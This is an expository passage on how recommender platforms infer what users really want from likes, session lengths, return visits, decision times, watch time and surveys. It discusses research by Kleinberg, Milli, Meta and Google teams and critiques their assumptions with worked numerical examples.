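In the earlier example, a viewer who finished a video had a 56% chance of having enjoyed it, a 33% chance of being angry, and an 11% chance of not having paid attention. Suppose the platform also records whether people press "like." Among viewers who finish, 10% of those who enjoyed the video press the button, compared with 1% of the angry ones and 0.1% of the inattentive ones.

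| State | After finishing | Chance of a like | After a like | After no like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyed | 56% | 10% | 94% | 53% |
| Angered | 33% | 1% | 6% | 35% |
| Inattentive | 11% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 12% |

A rare signal seldom helps, even if it is very informative when it occurs. A like, for example, is strong evidence of enjoyment, because viewers who enjoyed the video are ten times as likely to press the button as angry ones. But only 59 of every 1,000 people who finish the video press it. The other 941 include 500 who enjoyed the video and 330 who were angry, and the absence of a like barely helps the platform tell these two groups apart.

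A more frequent signal may help less. If a third of the happy viewers and a third of the angry ones leave a comment, comments will be common, but the ratio of enjoyment to anger among commenters will still be 5 to 3. Because some people press "like" on most things they enjoy and others never do, the platform also has to account for a viewer's habits before it draws any conclusion from a missing like.

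### Automatic and deliberate actions

In their paper on the inversion problem, Kleinberg and colleagues propose comparing actions that involve different amounts of thought. Clicking on an article may be nearly automatic, while reading it to the end or commenting on it may be more deliberate. Psychologists have validated measures of how automatic an action is, which a platform could apply to its own buttons. If people click on a kind of post far more often than they read or discuss it, clicks probably overstate how much they value it. Clicks are a safer guide when the more deliberate actions show the same preferences.

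Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even if a platform gives more weight to deliberate actions, those actions are still somewhat biased, so an analyst who wants to know what people would choose on full reflection has to extrapolate beyond every action in the data. Suppose an analyst rates clicks at 0.8 on a scale of automaticity from 0 to 1, and comments at 0.4. Users favor posts by their own group by 6 percentage points when they click and by 4 points when they comment. No recorded action scores 0, and three curves that fit both results exactly give different estimates of the fully deliberate preference. A straight line gives 2 points. If the bias grows with the square of automaticity, the curve flattens toward the deliberate end and gives 3.3 points. If the bias is proportional to some power of automaticity, the curve steepens and gives 0.

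Kleinberg and colleagues therefore want psychologists to build models that predict the size of an effect as well as its direction, and they say such models are still rare. They add that an imperfect inversion can be useful if it yields a "psychological uncertainty interval," which in this example would run from 0 to 3.3 points.

Actions also differ in more than how much thought goes into them. An angry reader, for example, may compose a comment with great care. In the Facebook audit by Agan and colleagues, users' reactions and comments favored their own group much more than their stated preferences did, so comments are not a close substitute for considered preferences.

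### Longer sessions and lower value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) formally models a user with conflicting preferences as two decision makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead, and the model makes the normative assumption that its preferences are the user's real ones. After each item, system 1 wants another with probability $p$, in which case the user continues without thinking. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 remains interested after each item with probability $q$, and while interested it gets an average value of $v$ per item. For every item, the user gives up $W$, the value of whatever they could be doing instead.

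A session therefore begins with items the user wants, $1/(1-q)$ of them on average, and may continue with items the user doesn't want, which average $p/(1-p)$. Its expected length $T$ and expected value $S$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The user knows roughly how sessions turn out and stays away if the expected value is negative. The table shows invented cases with $v = 2$ and $W = 1$.

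| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Most tempting | 0.8 | 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

If a platform changes its content and the average session grows from five items to eight, the value to the user may have risen to 8 or fallen to 2. If the platform keeps making its content more tempting, sessions lengthen to ten items, and then the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only temptation varies, the content that produces the longest sessions always gives the user zero value.

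Recording the length of every session, instead of just the average, would not solve the problem, because $p$ and $q$ affect the distribution of session lengths in the same way. A user with $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0.5$ produces the same distribution as one with $q = 0.5$ and $p = 0.8$. But if $v = 4$, a session is worth 14 to the user whose interest lasts and only 2 to the user who is easily tempted.

In the model, people may also enjoy tempting content more, so it isn't always bad. Longer sessions can also be worse for reasons other than temptation. For example, a platform might offer a long series of instructional videos when a single short one would have been enough. But Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if no content is very tempting and all of it has about the same value, maximizing session length gives users nearly the highest value available.

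They suggest combining session length with the number of people who visit. Suppose another user has something better to do, so $W = 1.5$. With $v = 2$, $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0.5$, a session is worth 1 to this user. If $p$ rises to 0.75, the session's value falls to −2 and this user leaves, while the user with $W = 1$ stays and has longer sessions. The average session among visitors grows from six items to eight, but the number of visitors halves. If the content had instead held people's interest for longer, both users would have stayed. Visitors also leave for unrelated reasons, such as a new rival app, so a platform would learn most by showing the new content to a random group and comparing that group with the other users.

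### Coming back

A platform that waits for people to quit may discover its mistake only after they have gone. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look instead at how soon people return. They assume that each session makes another visit more likely in two ways. Impulsive enjoyment has a strong effect that fades quickly, while real value has an effect that lasts. The rate at which a user visits at time $t$ is

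$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t}\left[\alpha_1(t')\,\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t-t')} + \alpha_2(t')\,\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t-t')}\right],$$

where the sum runs over the times $t'$ of earlier visits. The base rate $\mu$ does not depend on earlier sessions. $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the average numbers of extra visits that a session triggers through impulse and through value, and both depend on what the user saw in it. The numbers $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ determine how quickly the two effects fade. In the paper's simulations they are usually 4 and 1. If time is measured in days, the impulsive effect has dropped to 2% of its original strength a day after the session, and the effect of value to 37%.

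Agarwal and colleagues prove that the times of a user's visits, together with the content of each session, identify both the user's impulsive tastes and the tastes that reflect value. The proof requires that the effects of the two kinds of taste fade at different rates, that the sessions cover varied enough content, and that the platform not choose content according to when the user has visited. A feed that saves its best posts for people who have been away for a week would violate the last condition.

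The method worked well on simulated users, except when the two effects faded at the same rate. In that case, the estimates of both kinds of taste were very inaccurate. The method may also need a lot of data. One test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from a single simulated user. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, but this assumes that they also have similar tastes.

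The mathematics separates a fast effect from a slow one. Treating the slow effect as a measure of value assumes that people usually return to a platform deliberately, rather than out of habit. If someone opens an app every morning regardless of what they saw the day before, their visits raise the base rate $\mu$ and do little harm to the estimates. But if tempting videos build up a habit that lasts for weeks, the model will wrongly attribute the later visits to the videos' value. The drop in Facebook use after a paid four-week break, described earlier, may be a sign of such a habit. The model can also underestimate the value of a useful video, such as one that shows someone how to fix a dripping tap, because it gives them no reason to come back.

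Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive use. They cite evidence that value and long-term retention tend to go together, and expect return visits to generally be a better guide than engagement. That may be true of most users, but the method is least reliable for compulsive users, who have the most to gain from a correction. Kleinberg and colleagues' two-system model has the same weakness, because it assumes that system 2 alone decides whether to visit. They leave habit formation to future work.

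Less frequent visits are ambiguous too. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models users who return sooner after good recommendations but lose interest with heavy use. Someone who starts to visit less may have seen poor videos, or may have seen enough good ones for now. The platform should offer better videos in the first case and suggest a break in the second.

### How long people take to choose

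Decision times can provide information that choices alone do not. Suppose that on 60 evenings out of 100 someone would enjoy film A slightly more than film B, by 1 unit, and on the other 40 they would enjoy B much more, by 3 units. They choose A 60 times, although B is better by 0.6 units on average. An analyst who uses the logit rule will conclude that they prefer A, because the rule assumes that random influences are symmetric, and the analyst can't tell from the choices alone that this assumption is wrong.

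Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, replace the assumption of symmetry with one about speed. In many experiments, people decided faster when the options differed more, whether they were judging which of two numbers was larger or choosing between gambles. If the same is true of films, the person in the example will choose B quickly and A slowly. Let $p$ be the share of evenings on which they choose A, and let $F_A(t)$ and $F_B(t)$ be the shares of their A choices and B choices that take no longer than $t$ seconds. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that A must be at least as good as B on average if

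$$F_B(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_A(t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-p$ shows that the condition requires the person to have chosen A at least as often as B within any time limit. Suppose choosing B takes one second and choosing A takes three. Then 40 choices of B and none of A fall within a two-second limit, so the condition fails and the analyst can't conclude that the person prefers A. If choosing A takes two seconds and choosing B takes three, the condition holds.

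We can see why the test works by writing $D$ for the difference in value between A and B on a given evening. Its average is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \int_0^\infty \big[P(D > m) - P(D < -m)\big]\,dm.$$

A choice made within a short time limit implies a difference larger than some $m$. If A is chosen at least as often as B within every time limit, the expression in brackets is never negative, so the average isn't either. The analyst only needs to know that larger differences lead to faster choices, not how many seconds correspond to a given difference.

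If the analyst also assumes symmetry, decision times can rank options that the person has never compared. Someone who chooses a documentary slowly over a comedy but quickly over a quiz show probably prefers the comedy to the quiz show. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report in the 2021 published version that these methods predict choices with "remarkable" accuracy. In *Who Likes It More?*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025) have since used response times to study the preferences of groups in surveys.

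Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2017) instead model people as spending time on a choice to make it better, so they spend little time on choices that hardly matter. A quick choice could then mean that the person was nearly indifferent. They acknowledge that in some studies people took longer over gambles of similar value, which fits the assumption in *Time Will Tell* better. But choosing the next short video matters less than most choices in a laboratory, so their account may apply to feeds.

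Speed is also hard to interpret. The proposal to compare automatic and deliberate actions treats quick clicks as less trustworthy, while the response-time method treats them as signs of a strong preference. They could both be right. Someone who grabs chips without thinking is strongly drawn to them at that moment, and decision times may reveal this, but they don't show whether the person would endorse the choice on reflection. Decisions are also harder to time in a feed than in an experiment with two options on a screen, because the seconds before a swipe include time spent watching the current video, and the viewer hasn't seen the next one.

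### Breaks, autoplay and buttons

A platform can change its interface so that different mental states lead to different behavior. In the two-system model, a reminder to take a break interrupts system 1 and lets system 2 decide. The table above includes two kinds of content with eight-item sessions. If the content is tempting, three of the eight items are unwanted, so a break before a random item would end the session about three times in eight. If the content holds people's interest, nobody would leave because of the break. Kleinberg and colleagues add that the platform can learn from people who choose to turn on such reminders. If more people do so as sessions get longer, the extra time is probably unwanted.

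Autoplay has the opposite effect, since it lets people continue without deciding to. If a platform introduces it and people's viewing of celebrity gossip increases much more than their viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more tempting. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that such conclusions depend on the designer's idea of what the feature does to people, which the data alone can't supply. For example, a break might make a contented viewer notice that it is bedtime, and an analyst would then overestimate how much of the viewing was unwanted.

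The number of options on a page also matters. In a version of the model where people choose from several thumbnails, each one has some chance of triggering an impulsive click. If that chance is 10%, at least one thumbnail will trigger an impulsive click 27% of the time on a page of three and 65% of the time on a page of ten. A choice from ten options is therefore more likely to be impulsive than a choice from three, even though it may look like better evidence of preference.

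Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims (2018), in *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm*, tested how a page's design affects the behavioral traces people leave. They asked 578 people to choose a film to watch, twice, from a page that looked like a streaming service. On some versions of the page, people could see a film's details by hovering over it, and on others they had to click a button. Some versions showed only a poster for each film, and others added the title, year, genre and star rating. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they would like to see some of the films at that moment.

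People looked at more films when they only had to move the mouse, which takes less effort than clicking. Schnabel and colleagues counted a click for details, or a mouse resting on a film for more than two seconds, as a sign of interest. When people no longer had to click, the average number of such signs per person rose from 3.34 to 4.93 on pages with only posters, and from 3.59 to 4.89 on pages with more information. These are increases of 48% and 36% (the paper gives 32% and 27%, which are the differences divided by the higher numbers). A platform that compared the two designs by counting signs of interest might conclude that people liked the films more when they didn't have to click, although the films were only easier to inspect.

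The design had much less effect on what each trace meant. On average, people gave low ratings to films they had pointed at for less than half a second, and clearly higher ratings to films they had pointed at for more than two seconds or clicked on. These averages did not differ significantly between designs. Posters without text led to more short looks, presumably because people wanted to find out what the films were, but not to significantly more long ones. The stable ratings are encouraging for learning preferences from mouse movements. However, Schnabel and colleagues excluded everyone who rated their final choice 3 or lower, which removed some of the people whose actions and stated wishes disagreed most. After all exclusions, 444 of the original 578 participants remained.

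### Watch time and video length

Short-video apps depend heavily on watch time, which is hard to interpret because videos differ in length. Thirty seconds is all of a 30-second video but a sixth of a three-minute one. Ranking videos by seconds watched favors long videos, while ranking them by the percentage watched favors short ones. A common correction compares each view with typical views of videos of similar length. Another treats the watch time of a complete view as a lower bound on how long the viewer would have watched, since a 20-second video ends after 20 seconds even if the viewer would have watched for a minute.

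Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, extend this kind of correction to several signals at once. They work at Google and built their model for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Whenever the app shows someone a video, the model predicts several reactions, including watch time, completion, skips, likes, dislikes and answers to surveys. For a yes-or-no reaction $k$, such as a like, the predicted log odds are

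$$\ell_k = b_k(x_b) + \gamma_k\, h_k(m_k \odot z), \qquad \gamma_k > 0.$$

The first term is a baseline. It depends only on $x_b$, which contains the video's length, the viewer's usual behavior and the context of the session, but no information about whether this video suits this viewer. The second term depends on $z$, a set of hidden factors that the model estimates from all the app's data on the viewer and the video. The baseline learns separately, and the full model's errors never change it. This encourages the hidden factors to explain only what the baseline can't.

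Suppose one viewer usually likes 1% of videos and another likes 20%. If a video suits both equally well and adds 1.5 to each viewer's log odds of liking it, the chance of a like rises to 4.3% for the first viewer and 53% for the second. An analyst who looked only at the likes would think the video suited the second viewer far better. With the model, the analyst can attribute the difference in likes to the viewers' habits.

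### Giving the hidden factors a meaning

Chang and colleagues use three hidden factors, which represent how much of a video a person watches, how actively they respond, and whether the response is positive or negative. In their example, three people watch a long video to the end. One then scrolls on, one presses "like" and one presses "dislike." Their watch times are the same, but the second factor separates the person who scrolled on from the other two, and the third separates the like from the dislike.

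The basic mathematics doesn't make the factors mean these things. The model assumes that they follow independent bell curves, so they could mix as lasting taste and tiredness did in the earlier example. Locatello and colleagues proved that data alone can't undo such mixing. Chang and colleagues therefore use the mask $m_k$ in the formula to restrict which factors can influence which predictions. Predictions of viewing behavior can use only the consumption factor, and predictions of explicit feedback can use only the other two. If the model mixed consumption into the positive-or-negative factor, its viewing predictions would lose information they need and get worse.

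Each multiplier $\gamma_k$ must also be positive, so the model can't reverse a factor's sign for one prediction and keep it for another. The signals then fix the direction, because a good survey answer counts as positive and a dislike as negative. The researchers use these signals as anchors, assuming in advance how they relate to the hidden state and using them to interpret the rest.

When Chang and colleagues trained the model three times from scratch, the factors kept the same order and signs. Liked videos and videos with explicit negative feedback were 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations apart on the positive-or-negative factor. These results show that the restrictions make the factors stable, which is not guaranteed without them. The results are weaker evidence that the positive-or-negative factor measures enjoyment, because the model learned that factor partly by predicting likes and negative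 feedback. The team also does not publish the exact masks, so outsiders can't check how firmly the masks separate the second and third factors.

### What the model improved

The team compared the new model with the one YouTube Shorts already used. For yes-or-no reactions, they report PR-AUC, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when the videos a model ranks as most likely to get a reaction are the ones that do. Random guessing gets a score about equal to the share of views with that reaction, so scores for rare reactions tend to be low.

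| Reaction | Measure | Existing model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | PR-AUC | 0.252 | 0.319 |
| Dislike | PR-AUC | 0.0038 | 0.0054 |
| Completion | PR-AUC | 0.690 | 0.672 |
| Watch time | Typical error (lower is better) | 24.47 | 23.35 |

The largest gain was for likes. The baseline alone scored 0.186 and the hidden factors alone 0.072, but together they reached 0.319. This is consistent with a like depending on both how readily a person presses the button and how well the video suits them. For completion, the hidden factors alone scored 0.662, nearly as much as the full model.

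The new model predicted completion slightly worse overall, doing better on videos longer than a minute but worse on shorter ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that the old model relied on people finishing short videos more often, and that the new one captures "genuine user preference" much better. The first claim is plausible, but the second doesn't follow from these scores, which measure how well the models predict behavior. A model could do better on long videos without learning anything about enjoyment. Another result is better evidence that the correction for length works. The model's predicted watch time rises with a video's length, but the consumption score it uses for ranking stays roughly flat.

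A correction like this can also remove real preferences. If people finish more short videos partly because short videos are better made, the baseline will count that advantage as an effect of length. If someone watches and likes more videos than other people because they enjoy Shorts more, the baseline will count that enjoyment as habit. The second mistake matters little for choosing which of two similar videos to show that person, since the habit adds the same amount to both predictions. It matters more if the platform wants to know whether the person is enjoying the app at all.

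The ranking formula leaves out the factor for active responses because a strong reaction may be positive or negative. In the worked example, this would stop the platform from treating an angry comment as a sign of enjoyment. But the platform still has to tell anger from enjoyment when viewers press no buttons, and it can then rely only on past likes, dislikes and survey answers from similar viewers about similar videos.

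In a 14-day experiment on YouTube Shorts, the new model raised the platform's "primary viewer enjoyment metric" by 2.67%, without significant harm to the other measures the team monitored. This is a better test than predicting past behavior, because it shows what happened when the model changed what people saw. However, the paper does not define the metric or give a margin of error. If the metric measures watch time or return visits, it has the same ambiguities as the signals the model was meant to correct. If it comes from likes or survey answers, the model was evaluated partly on signals it had been trained to predict.

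## What does asking people add, and what does it leave unsettled?

If a platform can't tell whether someone who finished a video was happy or angry, it can ask them. But few people would put up with a question after every video, so the platform will have answers about only a tiny share of what people watch. To extend these answers to the rest, it has to learn which behavioral traces go with which answers.

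### Calibrating a log with a survey

Suppose a platform asks 1,000 randomly chosen people who have just finished a video whether they enjoyed it, and all of them answer. Of the 200 who opened the comments, 80 say yes. Of the 800 who didn't, 560 say yes. The platform can now estimate that 40% of the first group and 70% of the second enjoy what they finish. If 30% of the people who finish some other video open its comments, the platform can estimate, without asking any of them, that

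$$0.3 \times 40\% + 0.7 \times 70\% = 61\%$$

enjoyed it. The 40% figure has a standard error of only about 3.5 percentage points, so a modest number of answers can calibrate a log of billions of views.

Kleinberg and colleagues recommend this approach in their paper on the inversion problem. In their example, a survey of smart-pantry owners finds that 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes have fewer regrets. The manufacturer could apply the finding to other owners of the same ages. A small survey can also show which facts are worth recording for every user. After the Facebook audit, for instance, anyone correcting the News Feed would know to record whether the friend who wrote a post belonged to the user's own group.

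The method works only if the surveyed people and videos are comparable to the rest. If the surveyed videos were mostly about politics, many people may have opened the comments to argue, and the 40% figure would be wrong for comedy, where people open the comments to read more jokes. The link between traces and answers also has to stay the same. If a redesigned app opens the comments automatically, an open comment section is no longer related to enjoyment. Finally, the answers have to reflect the mental state the platform cares about. This is the hardest requirement to check because the platform can't observe enjoyment directly.

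### An anchor on Twitter

Some people volunteer answers by pressing buttons, and these answers can help calibrate a log of user behavior. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) studied notifications that Twitter's algorithm sent to users about other people's tweets. They represented value by a hidden variable $V$, which is 1 if the user values the notification and 0 if not, and aimed to estimate the probability that $V = 1$ given everything the user did. They used the "See less often" button as an anchor, assuming that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

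A simple version with invented numbers shows how one button can give meaning to the other traces. Suppose people press "See less often" on 2% of notifications and value half of all notifications. They must then press it on 4% of those they don't value. If that 4% is the same whatever else a person does, then for any behavior $b$,

$$P(V=1 \mid b) = 1 - \frac{P(\text{press} \mid b)}{0.04}.$$

If people who reply to the tweet press the button 0.4% of the time, they value 90% of the notifications they reply to. If people who click on the notification press the button 1.4% of the time, they value 65% of the notifications they click on.

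In the general version, let $a_1$ be the chance that someone who shows behavior $b$ and values the notification presses the button, and $a_0$ the chance for someone who shows the same behavior and doesn't value it. Then

$$P(V=1 \mid b) = \frac{P(\text{press} \mid b) - a_0}{a_1 - a_0}.$$

Milli and colleagues prove that value is identified if the analyst knows $a_0$ and $a_1$ for every pattern of behavior and the two are never equal. But the analyst can't estimate these chances from the log alone, because they depend on the hidden $V$. They therefore assume that pressing the button doesn't influence any other behavior in the model. They also assume that a press is equally strong evidence of value whatever the user did before it, so someone who opens a notification and then presses the button values the notification no more than someone who presses the button without opening it.

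Even then, the analyst has to choose some numbers. Milli and colleagues assumed that users value half of all notifications, reasoning that this figure only rescales the results. In the simple version, raising it to 80% would raise the estimate for replies from 90% to 96% and for clicks from 65% to 86%, leaving their order unchanged.

They also needed to know how much more often people open or click on notifications they value than on ones they don't. They estimated this by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with those its algorithm had chosen, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. Suppose people clicked on 10% of the random notifications and 15% of the chosen ones. Under that assumption, they would click on 20% of the notifications they value and 10% of the rest, so a click would double the odds that they valued a notification.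 If they instead valued a fifth of the random notifications, the figures would be 23.3% and 6.7%, and a click would multiply the odds by 3.5. Milli and colleagues call the estimate rough and advise using it with care, since an algorithm trained on clicks may attract more clicks for reasons other than value.

### Three readings of the same log

The team fitted three models to the same three days of data. The first assumed that all behaviors are unrelated once value is known. The second took into account that some actions require others. For example, nobody can reply to a tweet without opening it. The third, full model also allowed opening or clicking on a notification to make people more likely to press "See less often".

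| Behavior | Unrelated behaviors | Required actions only | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the notification | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watches the video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replies | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Lingers for over 12 seconds | 0 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Turns off notifications | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are the estimated probabilities that a user who shows the behavior values the notification. Most of the zeros in the first column were originally negative. This can happen because people often look at a notification to find out what it is, and only then ask for fewer like it. If 6% of those who click go on to press the button, the simple formula gives a probability of $1 - 0.06/0.04$, or minus 50%. The second model had the same problem to a lesser degree, with most actions counting as evidence that the user did not value the notification.

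Milli and colleagues preferred the full model partly because its results matched their expectations, for example that almost any action should raise the probability of value above 50%. This is weak evidence, because they added the last link after the second model failed to meet those expectations. But they also had an independent reason to add it, since people in the log pressed the button more often after looking. The full model also produced a sensible result that would have been hard to set by hand. Spending a long time in the app was strong evidence of value when a notification had brought the user there (0.91), but not when the user had clicked on the notification while already in the app (0.64).

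A different anchor would change what value means in the model. Someone who replies in anger, and never presses "See less often" because they enjoy the fight, leaves the same record as someone who loved the tweet. With "See less often" as the anchor, value means roughly not wanting to see fewer such tweets. Milli and colleagues accepted that the designer decides what value means by choosing the anchor and the links in the model. They advised against using likes as the anchor, because people also "like" tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. They suggested comparing the results with what users say in surveys, but they evaluated only how the behaviors in the model related to one another.

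### Meta's survey of interests

Only people who press a button act as anchors, but a survey can also reach people who would never press one. In January 2026, Meta described how it uses a survey to rank short videos on Facebook Reels. Every day, the app asks some randomly chosen users one question about a video they have just seen: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and Meta converts each answer to yes or no. It weights the answers to correct for uneven sampling and for people who don't respond.

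A small program called the User True Interest Survey model then learns to predict the answers, mainly from the predictions about users' behavior that Facebook's ranking system already makes. Videos with high predicted interest move up slightly in the feed, and those with low predicted interest move down.

The model replaced rules that inferred people's interests from the groups of similar videos they had engaged with. The paper on the model, by Mengxi Lv, Drew Hogg and colleagues, appeared in the Wednesday Poster Session at ACM RecSys in September 2025. According to its abstract, the rules performed poorly because of a feedback loop. If the feed shows someone a lot of cooking videos, for example, they will watch some of them, which leads the rules to recommend more.

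| | Old rules | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that agree with users' answers. Precision is the share of predicted matches that users confirm, and recall is the share of user-reported matches that the method predicted. Meta's figures imply that users said yes about 39% of the time. Out of 1,000 surveyed videos, the old rules would pick about 370, of which users would confirm about 180, while the new model would pick about 410, of which users would confirm about 260.

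The improvement is large, but the old rules were a weak baseline. A program that predicted "no" for every video would be right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules, although it would never find a match. The new model still misses about a third of the videos that people say match their interests.

Meta also tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's content standards fell by 0.34%. These are Meta's own figures, given without margins of error. Better ratings are to be expected, since the model was trained to predict survey answers. The test can't establish whether those answers were true, because the model treats a survey answer as the "true interest" in its name.

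### An answer is also behavior

The most serious objection to surveys is that answering one is itself a behavior, with causes that also have to be inferred. An answer depends on what the person feels, but also on the wording of the question, their mood, and how they like to see themselves. In the example of liking and habit, someone watched ten minutes of videos, so $L + H = 10$. Suppose the platform asks how many of those minutes were due to liking, and the person answers seven. If that is accurate, habit accounts for three. But if people overstate their liking by two minutes because they don't want to seem driven by habit, liking and habit account for five minutes each. To separate the two, the platform now has to guess how far people's answers are from the truth instead of how strong habit is.

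Some engineers skip this step. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), for example, assumes that questionnaire answers directly reflect users' true satisfaction.

The wording matters even when people answer carefully. In 2026, *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared three questions about recommended videos on a large social media platform. The first was Meta's question about interests, the second asked whether the video was worth the user's time, and the third asked how likely the user was to return to the platform for more posts like it. Each question received between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers, and the researchers averaged each user's answers within a category of content. The averages for the question about returning correlated at 0.58 with those for interest and 0.63 with those for time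 well spent, where 1 means perfect agreement.

Averages of only a few answers are noisy, which lowers correlations even between questions that measure the same thing. But noise alone would not explain why the pattern depended on the topic. For videos about learning or home repairs, answers about returning correlated more strongly with answers about time (0.69) than with answers about interest (0.55). For videos about celebrities and fashion, they correlated more strongly with answers about interest (0.65) than with answers about time (0.51).

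Bakhshi and colleagues also tested whether people's answers improved a model that predicted who would come back the next day. Adding the answers about returning raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%, while adding the answers about interest made no significant difference. A company that wants return visits might therefore prefer the question about returning. But a smart-pantry owner asked how likely they were to come back for more Doritos could truthfully answer "very likely" even if they wished they wouldn't.

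### Who answers

Most people ignore surveys, and those who respond are not typical. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) reported that users of a large recommender system responded to only about 2% of its satisfaction surveys, and that the response rate rose with the satisfaction score. Suppose 10,000 people liked a video and 10,000 disliked it, and that 3% of those who liked it and 1% of those who disliked it respond to a survey. The platform gets 300 good ratings and 100 bad ones, so 75% of viewers appear to have liked the video when only half did.

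Christakopoulou and colleagues at Google correct for this by dividing each answer by the estimated chance that the person would respond. In the example, the 300 good ratings count as $300/0.03 = 10{,}000$ and the 100 bad ones as $100/0.01 = 10{,}000$, which restores the even split. One part of their model estimates the chance of a response from the platform's data on the user, the item and the situation, and another estimates satisfaction.

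The correction works only if the platform can predict from its records who is likely to respond. If the people who liked the video and those who disliked it have identical records, the platform knows only that 400 people out of 20,000 responded. It will assign everyone a 2% chance of responding and weight all the answers equally, so the estimate will stay at 75%. The bias remains because responding depends on whether people liked the video, which is what the survey was supposed to measure. Christakopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is unbiased only when the predicted response rates are accurate.

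Their corrected model predicted ratings better for people who were unlikely to respond, but they could test this only on the ones who did respond. In a live experiment, signs of an unsatisfying experience, which the paper doesn't define, became less common in almost all groups of users. The drop was largest in the groups with the lowest response rates, as one would expect if the correction worked.

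People who respond to surveys can differ greatly from people who don't. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) used a model to estimate customers' satisfaction from transcripts of their customer service conversations. The estimates averaged 3.62 in the 537 conversations where the customer also returned a survey and 2.91 in the other 8,343. Here too, the researchers could check an estimate against a real rating only when the customer had given one.

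*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because people in an experiment can still choose whether to respond. For example, if a new ranking makes nobody happier but raises the response rate among satisfied viewers from 3% to 4%, the share of good ratings could rise from 75% to 80%. A similar change in who responds could account for part of the improvement in Meta's survey ratings. Meta says it still has work to do to reduce bias in how it samples and delivers its surveys.

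### Different mistakes

Answers are still useful, because they go wrong for different reasons than clicks do. Autoplay can make someone watch for longer, but it can't fill in a questionnaire for them. In the earlier example of a finished video, enjoyment and anger had odds of 5 to 3, and nothing the viewer did with the video could change them. Suppose the platform asks those viewers whether they enjoyed it. Of those who did, 90% say yes, and so do 20% of the angry ones, perhaps because they don't want to admit that they spent ten minutes being annoyed. After a yes, the odds of enjoyment are

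$$\frac{5 \times 0.9}{3 \times 0.2} = 7.5$$

to 1. A question that a fifth of angry viewers answer misleadingly therefore tells the platform more about this distinction than any amount of watching time could. The exact odds depend on the 90% and the 20%, which the platform would have to assume. But it only has to assume that happy viewers say yes more often than angry ones to conclude that a yes makes enjoyment more likely.

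A platform can also compare a survey-based ranking with other imperfect signals, such as reports and dislikes. *USM* (2024) describes a model trained on survey answers and corrected for differences in people's willingness to respond. After a content platform launched the model, reports of offensive or unwanted content fell by 1.75% and dislikes fell by 2.57%. People who never answer surveys can still report a post, so these results don't depend only on survey respondents.

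Answers and clicks can also be wrong in the same direction. Someone who likes to think of themselves as well informed may open serious articles, leave them unread and then rate them highly. A tired user may answer a survey as carelessly as they scroll. When answers and clicks disagree, as they did in the Facebook audit, trusting the answers is a normative assumption, though often a reasonable one.

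### Thinking it over with an algorithm

A question that pops up between two videos gives people little time to think. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, want algorithms to help people work out what they want. They take the term "reflective equilibrium" from the philosopher John Rawls, and use it for the choice a person would make after carefully considering all the information available at the time. If $D$ is the person's actual decision and $D^*$ the one they would make on reflection, the error is

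$$\varepsilon = D - D^*.$$

According to Ludwig and colleagues, someone who treats choices as revealed preferences assumes the error $\varepsilon$ is zero. A policymaker who enrolls everyone in a savings plan by default assumes everyone errs in the same direction. Designers of ordinary recommender systems assume the errors average out among similar people. The researchers want a method that allows for both mistakes and differences in preferences.

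Ludwig and colleagues believe an algorithm could offer far more people conversations like those in Save More Tomorrow, a program in which employees discussed their retirement savings with a financial consultant. Of 315 employees approached, 286 agreed to meet the consultant. Among those who did, 28% raised their savings immediately, 56% committed to an increase at their next pay raise, and 16% chose no increase.

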